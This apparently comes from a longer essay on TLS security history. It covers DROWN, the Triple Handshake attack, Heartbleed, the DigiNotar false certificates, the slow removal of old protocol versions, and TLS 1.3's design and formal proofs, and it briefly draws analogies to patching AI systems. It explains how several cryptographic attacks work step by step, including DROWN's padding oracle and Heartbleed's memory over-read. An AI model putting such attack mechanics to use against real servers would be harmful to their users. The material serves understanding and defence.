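In 1996, Wagner and Schneier expected their attacks on SSL 2.0 to become irrelevant once servers stopped accepting it. Twenty years later, 17 per cent of HTTPS servers still accepted it. *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) showed that such a server could expose connections made with TLS 1.2, even if the browser had never supported SSL 2.0.

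The attacker first records TLS connections that use RSA key exchange. If the server uses the same key for SSL 2.0, the attacker can send it altered copies of an encrypted premaster secret over SSL 2.0 and use the responses for a version of Bleichenbacher's attack.

The usual defence is for the server to continue with a random secret when the padding is wrong. This works in TLS because the client must prove that it knows the secret before the server sends anything encrypted. In SSL 2.0, the server sends an encrypted message first, and with an export cipher only five bytes of the key are secret, so the attacker can try all 2^40 possibilities.

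1. The attacker sends an altered ciphertext, and tries five-byte values until one of them decrypts the server's reply.
2. The attacker connects again and sends the same ciphertext. If the padding was correct, the server extracts the same five bytes as before, and the value from the first step decrypts the new reply too.
3. If the padding was wrong, the server has generated new random bytes, and the old value fails.

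The attacker can recognise correct padding because the server followed the standard advice for hiding it. Correct padding also reveals five bytes of the decrypted message, which speeds up the rest of the attack. Against a server this strict about message length, earlier methods would have needed about 12 million queries. DROWN needs about 20,000, each using two connections.

The attacker has to record about 1,000 TLS sessions to decrypt one, because most can't be converted into a form that SSL 2.0 accepts. One decrypted session is often enough, since a browser sends the same cookie or password in many sessions. The whole attack, including the search for the five-byte keys, took less than eight hours on computers rented from Amazon and cost $440.

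Disabling SSL 2.0 on a web server did not necessarily protect it, because many organisations used the same key on several machines. Although 17 per cent of HTTPS servers accepted SSL 2.0, 33 per cent were vulnerable, often because a mail server with the same key accepted it. Mail servers commonly send messages unencrypted when they can't agree on encryption, so many operators enabled every option they could, reasoning that bad encryption was better than none. This was sensible for mail, but it left 28 per cent of mail servers on the standard port accepting SSL 2.0, which endangered any website that shared their keys.

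Two bugs in OpenSSL made DROWN worse. OpenSSL's developers tried to disable SSL 2.0 by default in 2010 by removing its cipher suites from the list that servers offered. But they left the protocol's code in place, and a bug let a client choose a suite the server had not offered. Some servers therefore still accepted SSL 2.0 connections after their operators had turned the protocol off. The second bug, present since at least 1998, cut the attack's running time to less than a minute on a single processor core, which was fast enough to intercept live connections, including those to sites that preferred Diffie-Hellman. A programmer unknowingly fixed this second bug in March 2015 while correcting something else, but a year later 26 per cent of HTTPS servers were still exposed to the faster attack. After DROWN, OpenSSL made it impossible to configure a server in a vulnerable way.

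### The Triple Handshake: secure parts, insecure whole

Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues published the Triple Handshake attack in March 2014, in *Triple Handshakes and Cookie Cutters*. The attack combined three handshakes, each working as designed, to get around the 2010 repair to renegotiation. It did not need an old version or a weak cipher. Cryptographers had already proved the main key exchanges in TLS secure, each considered on its own, and the paper did not dispute those proofs.

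Suppose a user has a personal certificate for logging in to a bank and is willing to use it on another site that is malicious.

1. The user's browser connects to the malicious site, which opens its own connection to the bank. The attacker copies the random data from each connection to the other. The attacker then decrypts the browser's premaster secret and encrypts it again with the bank's key. Both connections now have the same master secret, but their Finished messages still differ, because the two handshakes contained different certificates.
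2. The browser reconnects to the malicious site and resumes its session, and the attacker does the same with the bank. A resumed handshake contains no certificates, so the attacker can forward every message unchanged. The Finished messages are now identical as well.
3. The attacker sends the bank a request, and the bank renegotiates in order to ask for the user's certificate. The attacker passes this handshake between the bank and the browser. The 2010 repair compares the Finished messages from the previous handshake, and these match. The user logs in, and the bank may treat the attacker's earlier request as the user's.

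The Diffie-Hellman version of the attack relied on clients not checking that the server's prime was actually prime, and no mainstream library checked this fully because a full check was too slow. The attack also required the browser to accept a change of server in the middle of a connection, which most of the programs tested did without warning. The practical danger was limited because few websites ask users for certificates.

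Apple patched its software in April 2014, according to *Attack of the week*, but the protocol took longer to fix. In September 2015, the IETF published a repair by Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Session Hash and Extended Master Secret Extension*. The extension computes the master secret from a hash of the whole handshake, including the certificates. Connections to two different servers then have different master secrets, so the attack fails at the first step.

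The proofs were still useful because they ruled out many attacks on the individual exchanges. But application developers had assumed that the program at the other end could not change during a connection, and nobody had proved this for a session that was resumed and then renegotiated. Bhargavan and colleagues argued that researchers should analyse TLS together with the applications that use it.

### The cost of staying compatible

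A browser update could protect users from some of these attacks but not all. Browser makers could block POODLE by disabling SSL 3.0, and Logjam by rejecting short primes, without waiting for websites to change. They had no comparable fix for DROWN, because TLS 1.2 required support for RSA key exchange and the weakness was in a protocol that the browser never used. The site's operator had to find every machine with the same key, including any run by other departments.

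It was still reasonable to care about compatibility, because a browser that refuses to open a site annoys its users today, while the attack it prevents may never happen. Aviram and colleagues accept that developers are right to value compatibility and will normally sacrifice it only when an attack is practical. But they argue that this is too late in cryptography, where the first sign of a weakness can appear long before anyone can exploit it. Export keys are the clearest example. The US government had wanted keys that only its own agencies could break, but after twenty years of faster computers and better algorithms, university researchers could break them too, as could almost anyone else with a few hundred dollars.

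TLS 1.2 was an improvement, but adding it to a server did not protect a connection while an attacker could still make one end use a weaker option. Users became safe only when browser makers and server operators removed the old options, which took far longer than designing the new ones. An iterate-and-patch approach to AI alignment likewise requires developers to withdraw faulty systems as well as build better ones. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, if its customers will tolerate the disruption. It can't recall a model that other people have already downloaded, and nobody can make that model useless the way browser makers could make an old protocol useless by dropping support for it.

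## The harm done and the speed of repair, from Heartbleed to today

There is very little evidence of how often criminals or governments used most of the attacks on TLS, or how much damage they did. A working attack in a laboratory shows only that the attack is possible. The best-measured failure is Heartbleed, which became public on 7 April 2014. It was a programming error in one library, not a flaw in the protocol.

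### Heartbleed: a missing length check

Heartbleed was in OpenSSL's code for the heartbeat extension, which lets one end of a connection check that the other is still there. One end sends a short text, called the payload, with a two-byte number giving the payload's length. The other end copies the payload into its reply. OpenSSL trusted the number without checking it against the payload. If the sender claimed a greater length, OpenSSL also copied whatever came next in its own memory:

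```
Claimed length   Payload   Reply
 4               bird      bird
40               bird      bird;user=meg;password=tulip42;id=7f3a9c
```

In the second request, the attacker sends four characters but claims to have sent 40. The other 36 come from the server's memory, which in this made-up case contains another user's login. A real attacker could ask for about 64 kilobytes at a time, and the memory might include the server's private key. A malicious server could read a client's memory in the same way. OpenSSL fixed the bug by adding a check that discards any heartbeat message whose claimed length is greater than its actual payload.

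Websites did not need the heartbeat extension. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues explain in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that it was meant for the DTLS variant of the protocol. OpenSSL still switched it on by default in version 1.0.1, released in March 2012, and operators could turn it off only by recompiling the library. The same version gave OpenSSL its first support for TLS 1.1 and 1.2, so an operator who upgraded to get the proper fix for BEAST got Heartbleed as well. Durumeric and colleagues think a code review would probably have caught the bug. But OpenSSL, which most secure websites depended on, had very little funding.

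The bug went unreported for two years, and then two groups found it within two weeks of each other. Neel Mehta of Google discovered it in March 2014. Google patched its own servers on 21 March and told OpenSSL's developers on 1 April. The next day the security firm Codenomicon found it independently. The developers decided to release a patch quickly once they knew that two groups had found it, and several makers of operating systems and network equipment, including Ubuntu and Cisco, first heard about the bug from the public announcement.

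### Fast patches, slow certificates

Durumeric and colleagues estimated that between about 24 and 55 per cent of popular sites that used HTTPS were vulnerable when Heartbleed was announced. They had to estimate because nobody had counted the vulnerable servers beforehand. The upper limit comes from a count two days after the announcement, when 60 per cent of these sites supported heartbeats and 91 per cent of those ran web server software that could have the bug. For the lower limit, they counted only sites that ran the same software and had supported TLS 1.1 or 1.2 before the announcement, since these almost certainly used a version of OpenSSL with the bug. At least 44 of the 100 most popular websites were vulnerable.

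All but five of the top 100 sites were safe within 22 hours, and the rest within 48. Among the million most popular sites, 11.5 per cent of those with HTTPS were still vulnerable after two days, so between half and four-fifths of those originally vulnerable had already patched. Progress slowed sharply after two weeks, and 3.1 per cent of the HTTPS sites were still vulnerable on 4 June.

Patching stopped the leak but did nothing about a private key already stolen. The operator also had to create a new key, get a new certificate for it, and have the certificate authority revoke the old one. Of every 1,000 sites still vulnerable two days after the announcement, about 730 patched within the next month, but only 101 replaced their certificates. Of those 101, about 14 reused the old private key, which made the replacement pointless, and 19 revoked the old certificate.

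These were the slower operators, but operators overall did not do much better. Dumitraș (2014) reports that after three weeks, over 73 per cent of the vulnerable certificates had not been replaced and over 87 per cent had not been revoked. Anyone who had stolen the private key for one of these certificates could go on impersonating the site.

Durumeric and colleagues suspect that operators skipped this work because they didn't know whether anyone had taken their keys. In 2008, a fault in the Debian operating system's version of OpenSSL had limited new keys to a few hundred thousand possibilities, much the same mistake as Netscape's in 1995. Operators knew that those keys were unsafe, and they replaced their certificates faster than they did after Heartbleed, even though they patched the fault itself more slowly.

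Revocation was also expensive. Browsers had to download lists of revoked certificates, and after Cloudflare revoked all of its customers' certificates, one authority's list grew from 2 kilobytes to 4.7 megabytes. Cloudflare estimated that distributing it would cost about $400,000 a month.

The industry has since reduced the problem by making certificates expire sooner, which shortens the time a thief can use a stolen key. *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026) found that 77 per cent of certificates on popular sites were valid for between 48 and 90 days. New certificates have been limited to 200 days since March 2026, and the limit will fall to 47 days in 2029.

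A reminder prompted some operators to patch. Three weeks after the announcement, Durumeric and colleagues emailed half of the network operators who still had vulnerable servers. Eight days later, 39.5 per cent of this group had started patching, compared with 26.8 per cent of those who had not yet been emailed. All 17 operators who answered a survey had already known about Heartbleed. Their most common explanations were that they did not control the remaining vulnerable machines or that their scans had missed them.

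### What attackers did with Heartbleed

The first attempt to exploit Heartbleed on the networks that Durumeric and colleagues monitored came 21.5 hours after the announcement. By the end of April they had recorded 5,948 attempts from 692 machines. About two thirds came from two services that let people test websites for the bug, so these numbers exaggerate hostile activity. Seven sources successfully exploited 12 machines, not counting a decoy server.

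Some thefts are well documented. In April 2014, the Canada Revenue Agency announced that someone had used Heartbleed to steal the social insurance numbers of about 900 taxpayers. Twelve customers of BTCJam, a bitcoin company, lost 28 bitcoins, then worth about $6,500, and BTCJam refunded the customers.

The link to Heartbleed is less certain for the largest reported loss. Community Health Systems, an American hospital company, disclosed in August 2014 that intruders had taken data on about 4.5 million patients. TrustedSec, a security firm, attributed the break-in to Heartbleed, citing an unnamed person close to the investigation, but Community Health Systems did not mention the bug in its disclosure.

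It is even harder to say whether anyone exploited Heartbleed before April 2014. Durumeric and colleagues searched old recordings of traffic from four networks and found no attempts. This is good evidence against mass scanning in the periods recorded. But the recordings left out most of the two years the bug existed, and they would not show attacks on a few chosen servers elsewhere. The programme for a later talk at the Chaos Computer Club's congress mentioned suspicious traffic from months before the announcement. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, describe the theft of keys through Heartbleed as undetectable. An operator without recordings of the network traffic could not rule it out.

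### Attacks without known victims

There is no well-documented victim of any of the attacks on the protocol itself, including the renegotiation flaw, BEAST, CRIME, BREACH, Lucky Thirteen, the RC4 attacks, POODLE, FREAK and DROWN. For Logjam, the only hint of a victim is the inconclusive leak about the US National Security Agency.

It does not follow that nobody used them. The traces an attack leaves depend on how it works, and some leave none.

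| Attack | What an investigator might find |
|---|---|
| Renegotiation flaw | An unexpected second handshake and a malformed request |
| BEAST | Unusual requests from the victim's browser |
| CRIME, BREACH | Many requests with slightly different guesses in the address |
| POODLE | A fallback to SSL 3.0, then hundreds of rejected records |
| FREAK, Logjam with a 512-bit prime | An export handshake from a browser that does not offer one |
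| DROWN | Thousands of SSL 2.0 connections |
| Logjam with a precomputed 1024-bit prime | Nothing |
| Decrypting recordings with a stolen RSA key | Nothing |

To detect the attacks that do leave traces, an operator would have to keep detailed logs and know what to look for. Most of the flaws had existed for years before anyone published an attack, and by then the relevant logs would usually be gone. In the last two cases, the attacker only listens to the traffic and does the rest on another computer. The browser and server behave as usual, so logging at either end would not reveal the attack.

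Criminals probably made little use of most of these attacks, which take patience and access to the victim's network, because they had easier ways to steal passwords. A government that wants to read particular people's traffic has more patience and better access, and is less likely to be found out. The absence of known victims is therefore fairly reassuring about ordinary crime, but much less so about espionage.

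Engineers usually repaired TLS because researchers had looked for faults and published what they found, and rarely because they had seen the protocol hurt someone. This affects how far TLS supports the iterate-and-patch view of AI alignment. If AI developers had to wait for visible harm before correcting a system, they would have less evidence to work with than the designers of TLS did.

### DigiNotar: a false certificate for Google

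The best-documented mass interception of encrypted web traffic from these years relied on false certificates, not a flaw in TLS. In June 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority trusted by browsers worldwide. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) is the report of the investigation for the Dutch government. On 1 July the intruder reached the servers that issued certificates, and on 10 July created the first false one. DigiNotar detected the intrusion on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month believed it had the situation under control.

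DigiNotar had missed a certificate that was valid for every Google subdomain, including Gmail. Attackers used it against people in Iran for several weeks in August. They probably planted false entries in the servers that translate domain names into network addresses, so that a browser trying to reach Google connected to their machine instead. Because the certificate carried DigiNotar's genuine signature, the browser accepted it and opened a secure connection to the attackers. The attack ended only after somebody published the certificate on 28 August.

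The failure was in how certificates were issued. It could have happened even if every program involved had followed the TLS specification perfectly, and a better cipher or handshake would not have prevented it.

The number of victims can be estimated only because many browsers check with the certificate authority that a certificate is still valid. DigiNotar's logs recorded these checks for the Google certificate from 298,140 IP addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran. Most of the addresses outside Iran that the investigators examined were relays that people use to hide their location. The estimate is rough because several people can share an address, one person can use several, and some old browsers did not make the check.

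iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security* reports that DigiNotar had no antivirus software and poor password security. Yet according to ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, an independent auditor had checked the company every year. The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not be sure that they had found them all, because the intruder had tampered with the logs. Nobody could safely trust any of DigiNotar's certificates after that, and the company filed for bankruptcy, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of certificate issuer DigiNotar* records.

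A later system, Certificate Transparency, makes this kind of attack less likely to go unnoticed for weeks, though an intruder can still obtain a false certificate. Certificate authorities enter new certificates in public logs, where a company such as Google can look for any that it did not request. By June 2026, about 80 per cent of the sites that responded to Helme's survey had certificates with proof of such an entry.

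### What no patch could undo

Revoking the false certificate stopped the interception but did not undo it. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, pointed out that the attackers could have captured Gmail users' login cookies, which would let them read stored email and use the account to reset the victim's passwords on other services. DigiNotar gave the list of addresses to Google so it could warn people. Those users could change their passwords, but they could not take back messages someone had already read. In a country that imprisons dissidents, that could matter far more than a stolen credit card number. The list of addresses does not show whether anyone was arrested as a result.

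Engineers also can't go back and protect traffic that an attacker has already recorded. In May 2014, only 44 per cent of the connections in the monitoring data used by Durumeric and colleagues had forward secrecy, which prevents someone who steals a server's long-term private key from decrypting recorded traffic. Heartbleed had just shown how somebody might steal those keys, but the use of forward secrecy barely increased between April and August.

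The same problem arises with future quantum computers, which could break the key exchanges that TLS has traditionally used. *Mind the Gap* (Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this danger from that of forged server signatures. Forging a signature requires a quantum computer at the time of the connection, so engineers have until such computers exist to replace the signatures. But an attacker can record a key exchange now and may be able to break it decades later. Each unprotected connection therefore adds to the traffic that could eventually be decrypted, even if engineers replace the key exchange afterwards.

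Whether a TLS failure was recoverable depends on whose loss is considered. The web as a whole recovered from DigiNotar within weeks, but some of the people affected in Iran may never have recovered. In both DigiNotar and Heartbleed, the harm fell on users, and the people who could repair the system were still free to do so. No attacker stopped OpenSSL from publishing a patch or browser makers from withdrawing their trust in DigiNotar. People who hold the first-critical-try view worry about an AI failure that would prevent people from making such repairs.

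### How long the old options lasted

OpenSSL released its patch for Heartbleed 17 days after Google first patched its own servers. Flaws in the protocol itself took far longer to remove, even when engineers already had a replacement. The table's second column gives the year specialists described the weakness, and the fourth gives the year the IETF formally banned the option. Each share is the proportion of servers that still accept the old option, whether or not anyone uses it.

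| Old option | Weakness known | Fix specified | Banned | Servers still offering it | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL 2.0: undetected downgrades | 1995 | 1996 (SSL 3.0) | 2011 (RFC 6176) | About 0.25% of public web servers, December 2024 | Kopriva |
| RC4: biased keystream | 2001 | 2008 (AES-GCM in TLS 1.2) | 2015 (RFC 7465) | 0 to 0.3% of sampled popular sites, 2026 | Wickramasinghe and colleagues |
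| SSL 3.0: unchecked padding | 2014 | 1999 (TLS 1.0) | 2015 (RFC 7568) | About 1.4% of public web servers, December 2024 | Kopriva |
| TLS 1.0: predictable starting values | 2002 | 2006 (TLS 1.1) | 2021 (RFC 8996) | About 22% of public web servers, December 2024 | Kopriva |
| CBC suites: MAC before padding | 2001 | 2008 (AEAD in TLS 1.2) | Removed from TLS 1.3 in 2018, but not from TLS 1.2 | About half of sampled independently run sites, 2026 | Wickramasinghe and colleagues |

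SSL 3.0 differs from the other cases because its replacement came out 15 years before POODLE, so nobody had to invent a repair in 2014. In the other cases, specialists knew about the weakness for 14 to 19 years before a ban, though the IETF never banned the CBC suites in TLS 1.2. The long delay came after the fix was available, while everyone waited for everyone else to upgrade.

The figures for public web servers come from *Changes in SSL and TLS support in 2024* (Kopriva, 2024), which used scans by the search engine Shodan. They are percentages of all addresses that answer on the usual port for HTTPS. Only about 44 per cent of those supported even TLS 1.2, so the old versions are more common among working TLS servers than the percentages suggest. The sample used by Wickramasinghe and colleagues has the opposite bias, because it contains only popular sites that support TLS 1.3. Even there,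 between 10.5 and 18 per cent still accepted TLS 1.0 or 1.1, depending on the type of site. In September 2025, 23.5 per cent of the roughly 150,000 popular websites tracked by SSL Labs' *SSL Pulse* supported TLS 1.0, and 1 per cent supported SSL 3.0.

The oldest versions are now disappearing faster. Kopriva (2025), in *Positive trends related to public IP ranges from the year 2025*, found that the number of web servers supporting SSL 3.0 fell during the year from almost 2 million to just over 1 million, and the number supporting SSL 2.0 fell from 320,000 to 145,000.

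Hardly anyone connects with these versions any more. In June 2026, Helme recorded the TLS version for roughly 647,000 sites. Only 106 connected with TLS 1.0, and none with TLS 1.1. A server that accepts TLS 1.0 will normally use a newer version with a modern browser, and modern browsers refuse TLS 1.0 unless somebody changes their settings. The 22 per cent is therefore much less alarming than it looks, though operators were just as unconcerned about leaving SSL 2.0 enabled until the DROWN attack.

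### Who could force a change

A few browser makers could end the use of an old option on the public web by refusing to accept it, but they were often reluctant to break the sites that still relied on it. Kotzias, Razaghpanah and colleagues (2018), in *Coming of Age*, found that browsers adopted new algorithms quickly but dropped old ones slowly. Much other software also offered unsafe ciphers, probably without its makers realising.

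Large hosting companies have similar power over servers. Two days after the Heartbleed announcement, ten networks, nearly all belonging to hosting or cloud companies, contained over half of the vulnerable HTTPS servers, although they had less than 9 per cent of all HTTPS servers. When a few of these companies patched their machines on 22 and 23 April, the vulnerable share of all HTTPS servers fell from 4.6 to 2.6 per cent in a single day. Cloudflare (2025) reported that it had automatically strengthened the encryption for more than 6 million domains in a year, presumably without most of their owners doing anything.

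But a hosting company also wants its customers' sites to work for every visitor, so it may add new protection without removing the old options. Wickramasinghe and colleagues compared sites that used a new key exchange designed to resist quantum computers with sites that did not. On the large platforms, 18 per cent of the sites with the new key exchange also accepted TLS 1.0 or 1.1, compared with 14.7 per cent of those without it. Sites that seemed to run their own servers showed the opposite pattern, with 10.5 per cent of those using the new key exchange accepting the old versions, compared with 11.9 per cent of the rest. An owner who upgrades deliberately is more likely to remove the old settings at the same time.

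Browser makers and hosting companies could do little about embedded devices, which are computers built into other equipment. Durumeric and colleagues found Heartbleed in printers, security cameras, firewalls, video-conferencing systems and a checkout system for pizza shops. More than two weeks after the announcement, these devices made up 56 per cent of the 588,686 vulnerable machines found in a scan of the whole public internet. The researchers left them out of their email experiment because the people running them probably had no way to install a patch. Owners depend on the manufacturer for patches, and it may have stopped supporting the product or gone out of business.

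SSL 2.0 survives largely on neglected equipment like this. Kopriva (2025), in *SSL 2.0 turns 30 this Sunday*, counted nearly 423,000 public addresses that still supported it on some port, more than half of them in the United States, Kazakhstan and Tunisia. Kopriva was less worried about the protocol itself than about the many other security updates these machines had probably missed. Old systems also still use SSL 2.0 on organisations' private networks, where internet scans can't reach them and nobody has counted them.

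## TLS 1.3: design alongside formal analysis, 2014 to 2018

The IETF's TLS working group published its first draft of TLS 1.3 in April 2014, the month Heartbleed became public. The group went through 29 drafts before releasing the final standard in August 2018. It asked researchers to analyse the drafts while it could still change them. Van der Merwe calls this process design-break-fix-release, in contrast to the design-release-break-patch process of earlier versions.

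Cremers, Horvat and colleagues argued in *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3* (2017) that the old approach had been valid until about 2011, because few attacks were practical and new versions came out often enough to deal with them. That seems generous, since the IETF published TLS 1.1, its response to Vaudenay's padding attack, about four years after his paper, and TLS 1.1 still left a timing difference that researchers later exploited.

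### Why the method changed

Van der Merwe's explanation, developed with Kenneth Paterson, begins with the limits of the available tools. When TLS 1.2 came out in 2008, researchers couldn't have analysed it properly even if the working group had asked. One early proof, from that year, covered only a key exchange in which neither side proved its identity. Another team's 2010 proof left out the encryption of the Finished messages and assumed a stronger RSA padding than TLS used. Researchers developed a workable definition of security for the real handshake only in 2012, and the programs that help people check proofs were maturing around the same time. Van der Merwe therefore considers the old process understandable, "natural even", for its time.

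Researchers also had little incentive to help before a release. The surest way to build a reputation was to break a protocol that millions of people already used, which left those people exposed until somebody fixed it. With TLS 1.3, researchers could publish at the same leading conferences by proving results about a draft. Many of them already knew the protocol well from years of attacking it. The working group changed parts of the design to make proofs easier, and met the researchers at a workshop in February 2016 called "TLS Ready or Not?".

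The working group wanted to make TLS more secure, but it was also under pressure to make it faster. In 2013 Google had designed a protocol called QUIC, which let a browser send data without waiting for a reply if it had connected to the server before. Blanchet (2017), in *TLS 1.3 Verification*, calls security and speed "potentially contradictory goals" and concludes that the new protocol needed extensive analysis before anyone deployed it.

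### A shorter handshake

In TLS 1.2, a client had to learn the server's choices before it could send its half of the key exchange. In TLS 1.3, the client guesses which Diffie-Hellman group (the prime and base, or the elliptic curve) the server will accept and sends its half immediately. The handshake for a new connection normally goes as follows.

| Message | Sender | Main contents | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
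| ClientHello | Client | 32 random bytes, supported algorithms, g^Y | No |
| ServerHello | Server | 32 random bytes, chosen algorithms, g^X | No |
| EncryptedExtensions | Server | Settings that the key exchange does not need | Yes |
| Certificate | Server | The server's public key, with its certificate | Yes |
| CertificateVerify | Server | A signature on a hash of all the messages so far | Yes |
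| Finished | Server | A MAC over the handshake so far | Yes |
| Finished | Client | A MAC over the handshake so far | Yes |

Both ends can compute g^(XY) after the ServerHello, so the server encrypts everything that follows, including its certificate. The client can send data after one round trip instead of two. If the client guessed a group that the server does not accept, the server requests another, which adds a round trip.

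The most important change for security in TLS 1.3 is that the signature covers every handshake message sent before it. In TLS 1.2 it did not cover the cipher suite, which made Logjam possible. Breaking the key exchange does not help an attacker forge the signature, because the signing key is separate. Dowling, Fischlin and colleagues (2021) found in *A Cryptographic Analysis of the TLS 1.3 Handshake Protocol* that the keys in the full handshake would be just as secret without the Finished messages, on which earlier versions relied heavily.

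Much of the new design came from OPTLS, a protocol that Hugo Krawczyk and Hoeteck Wee had designed alongside a security proof. OPTLS assumed that a server's certificate would contain a long-term Diffie-Hellman value, whereas real certificates contain signing keys. The working group considered letting a server sign a separate Diffie-Hellman value and reuse it for many connections. But an attacker who gained access to the signing key just once could then have signed their own value and impersonated the server for a long time. The group decided that the signature must also cover fresh data from the client. This made the protocol slower, because the server has to produce a new signature for every full handshake.

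### From one secret to many keys

TLS 1.3 derives its keys in stages, using two operations built from a hash function. Extract mixes a new secret into the previous one. Expand turns a secret into a key for one particular purpose. In outline:

```
early secret     = Extract(0, pre-shared key)
                   -> keys for data sent before the server replies
handshake secret = Extract(early secret, g^(XY))
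                   -> keys for the rest of the handshake
master secret    = Extract(handshake secret, 0)
                   -> keys for application data and for resumption
```

A pre-shared key is a secret that both ends already have, usually from an earlier connection. If there is none, they use zeros instead. The outline leaves out a small step in which each end applies Expand to one secret before mixing it into the next.

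Expand takes a secret, a label and usually a hash of the messages so far. For example, the client's key for application data comes from the master secret, the label "c ap traffic", and a hash of everything from the ClientHello to the server's Finished message. The server's key uses a different label. Someone who learns one of these final keys can't compute the others.

Including the messages also stops two different conversations from ending up with the same keys. The IETF added this to older versions in 2015 as an extension to fix the Triple Handshake attack, and TLS 1.3 builds it into the protocol.

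### What the designers removed

Most of the security improvement came from leaving things out.

| Removed from TLS 1.3 | Attacks this prevents | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| RSA key exchange | Bleichenbacher's attack and its successors; decrypting recordings with a stolen RSA key | Ephemeral Diffie-Hellman |
| CBC suites, with the MAC computed before encryption | Vaudenay's attack, BEAST, Lucky Thirteen, POODLE | AEAD, which encrypts and authenticates in one algorithm |
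| RC4 | Attacks on its biased keystream | AEAD |
| Compression | CRIME | None |
| Renegotiation | The 2009 renegotiation attack, Triple Handshake | Separate messages for changing keys and authenticating the client later |
| Primes chosen by the server | Logjam | A fixed list of strong groups |
| Export suites (already gone from TLS 1.1) | FREAK, Logjam | None |
| MD5 signatures | SLOTH | Stronger hash functions |

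SLOTH, from 2016, exploited collisions, which are pairs of different messages with the same hash. A signature on one message is also valid for the other. TLS 1.2 allowed signatures using the hash function MD5 in 2008, three years after researchers had shown how to find MD5 collisions. SLOTH showed that collisions mattered for the way TLS used signatures, contrary to what some practitioners had believed.

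These removals protect only connections that use TLS 1.3, and a server's support for an older version can weaken even those. Bhargavan and colleagues point out that an attacker can sometimes use an RSA padding oracle in TLS 1.2 to obtain signatures. If the server uses the same key for both versions, the attacker could use such a signature to impersonate it in TLS 1.3, even though TLS 1.3 has no RSA key exchange. TLS 1.3 also does not stop BREACH, because websites still compress their own pages.

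### A hidden signal against downgrades

Most clients and servers would need to support TLS 1.2 for years, so the new signature gave no protection if an attacker could make them fall back to the older version. Researchers noticed this problem only after at least ten drafts. A man in the middle could change the ClientHello so that the client seemed to support nothing newer than TLS 1.2. The server would then use the old signature, which does not cover the whole handshake, and the attacker could try an attack like Logjam.

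The client had no trustworthy way to find out in time that the server supported something better. Bhargavan, Fournet and Kohlweiss (2016), in *miTLS*, describe the solution their group helped to develop. The old signature does cover the server's random data, so a server that supports TLS 1.3 puts a marker there. In the final standard, if such a server agrees to TLS 1.2, the last eight of its 32 random bytes are the letters `DOWNGRD` followed by the byte 01. A client that supports TLS 1.3 ends the connection if it finds these bytes. Old clients ignore them, and an attacker who changes them invalidates the signature.

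The downgrade signal gives full protection only when the older connection would use ephemeral Diffie-Hellman. In TLS 1.2's RSA key exchange, the server does not sign the random data that carries the signal, so an attacker can remove it, and only the Finished messages can reveal the change.

### Faster data that an attacker can repeat

A client that has connected to a server before can send data with its first message. The specification calls this zero round-trip time, or 0-RTT, because the client does not wait for a reply. The client encrypts this early data with a key derived from the pre-shared key and its own ClientHello.

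The server has contributed no new randomness to that key, so it can't tell a new message from an exact copy. Suppose a banking app sends "pay Bob 10" as early data. An attacker on the network can't read or alter the message, but can record it and send it again. If the bank's server accepts the copy, it pays Bob twice. Resending ordinary TLS 1.3 data in a new connection fails, because the keys depend on 32 random bytes the server chose for the original connection.

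The working group knew this and accepted the risk for speed. The standard states that TLS has no built-in protection against replay of early data. It recommends defences, such as accepting each pre-shared key only once or remembering recent ClientHello messages, but these are awkward for a website with many servers, which would all have to share the same record. Early data also lacks forward secrecy, because anyone who later steals the pre-shared key can decrypt a recording of it. An earlier draft included a Diffie-Hellman version with better forward secrecy, but the group dropped it at draft 13 to make the protocol simpler and faster.

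Bhargavan and colleagues described how an attacker could replay an authenticated client's early data. The group then added warnings about replay but did not change the feature. Dowling and colleagues confirmed that a replay does not endanger the keys derived later in the same handshake, so the damage is limited to the early data.

The TLS 1.1 designers also knowingly accepted a weakness when they left a small timing difference in the protocol. They assumed that nobody could exploit it, whereas the TLS 1.3 designers documented exactly which guarantee was missing. An application can refuse early data, or use it only for requests that are harmless to repeat, such as loading a picture. But application developers may turn it on for speed without reading the warning.

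### Two kinds of proof

Formal analysis means proving that a model of the protocol meets a stated goal against a stated attacker. A proof can be symbolic or computational, depending on how the model represents cryptography.

A symbolic model treats messages as abstract expressions and encryption as perfect, so an attacker without the key learns nothing about an encrypted message's contents. The attacker can still read, block, alter and replay everything on the network, and combine anything learned so far. The researcher writes the rules of the protocol, and a program such as Tamarin or ProVerif searches for any sequence of steps that would violate a security goal, however many connections are running at once.

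Cremers and colleagues give a very small example, in which Alice chooses a new random number and sends it encrypted with a key. The goal is that the attacker never learns the number:

```
for every sender A, key k, number n and time i:
    if A sends n encrypted with k at time i,
    there is no time j at which the attacker knows n
```

This is true if the attacker controls only the network, but false if the attacker can also steal keys, since k is enough to decrypt the message. The researcher must then add the condition that nobody has stolen k. For forward secrecy, the condition is weaker and rules out only thefts before time i. Alice's protocol fails this test because an attacker can record the message and steal the key later. TLS 1.3 passes the equivalent test when it uses Diffie-Hellman. Much of the work in a real analysis is finding out exactly which thefts leave a protocol secure.

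Computational models are closer to real cryptography. Messages are strings of bits, and the attacker is any program with limited time, which may guess keys or exploit statistical patterns. Secrecy becomes a game. After watching and interfering with the protocol, the attacker receives either the real session key or a random string of the same length, depending on a coin toss, and has to say which it is. The attacker's advantage is

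`2 × (probability of a correct answer) − 1`

An attacker who guesses blindly has an advantage of 0, and one who is right 75 per cent of the time has an advantage of 0.5. A proof shows how to turn any attacker with a noticeable advantage into a method for doing something that cryptographers believe is infeasible, such as forging a signature or breaking Diffie-Hellman. Researchers usually write these proofs by hand. The CryptoVerif program can construct and check them, but it needs human guidance for all but small protocols.

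Earlier versions of TLS failed this game because they used the same keys for the Finished messages and for the data that followed. An attacker who received a string could tell whether it was the real key by trying to decrypt the recorded Finished message with it. This did not help in an actual attack, but it meant that the standard definition of security did not apply, and researchers had to invent a more complicated one. The designers of TLS 1.3 used separate keys for the handshake and the data, partly so that the standard definition would apply.

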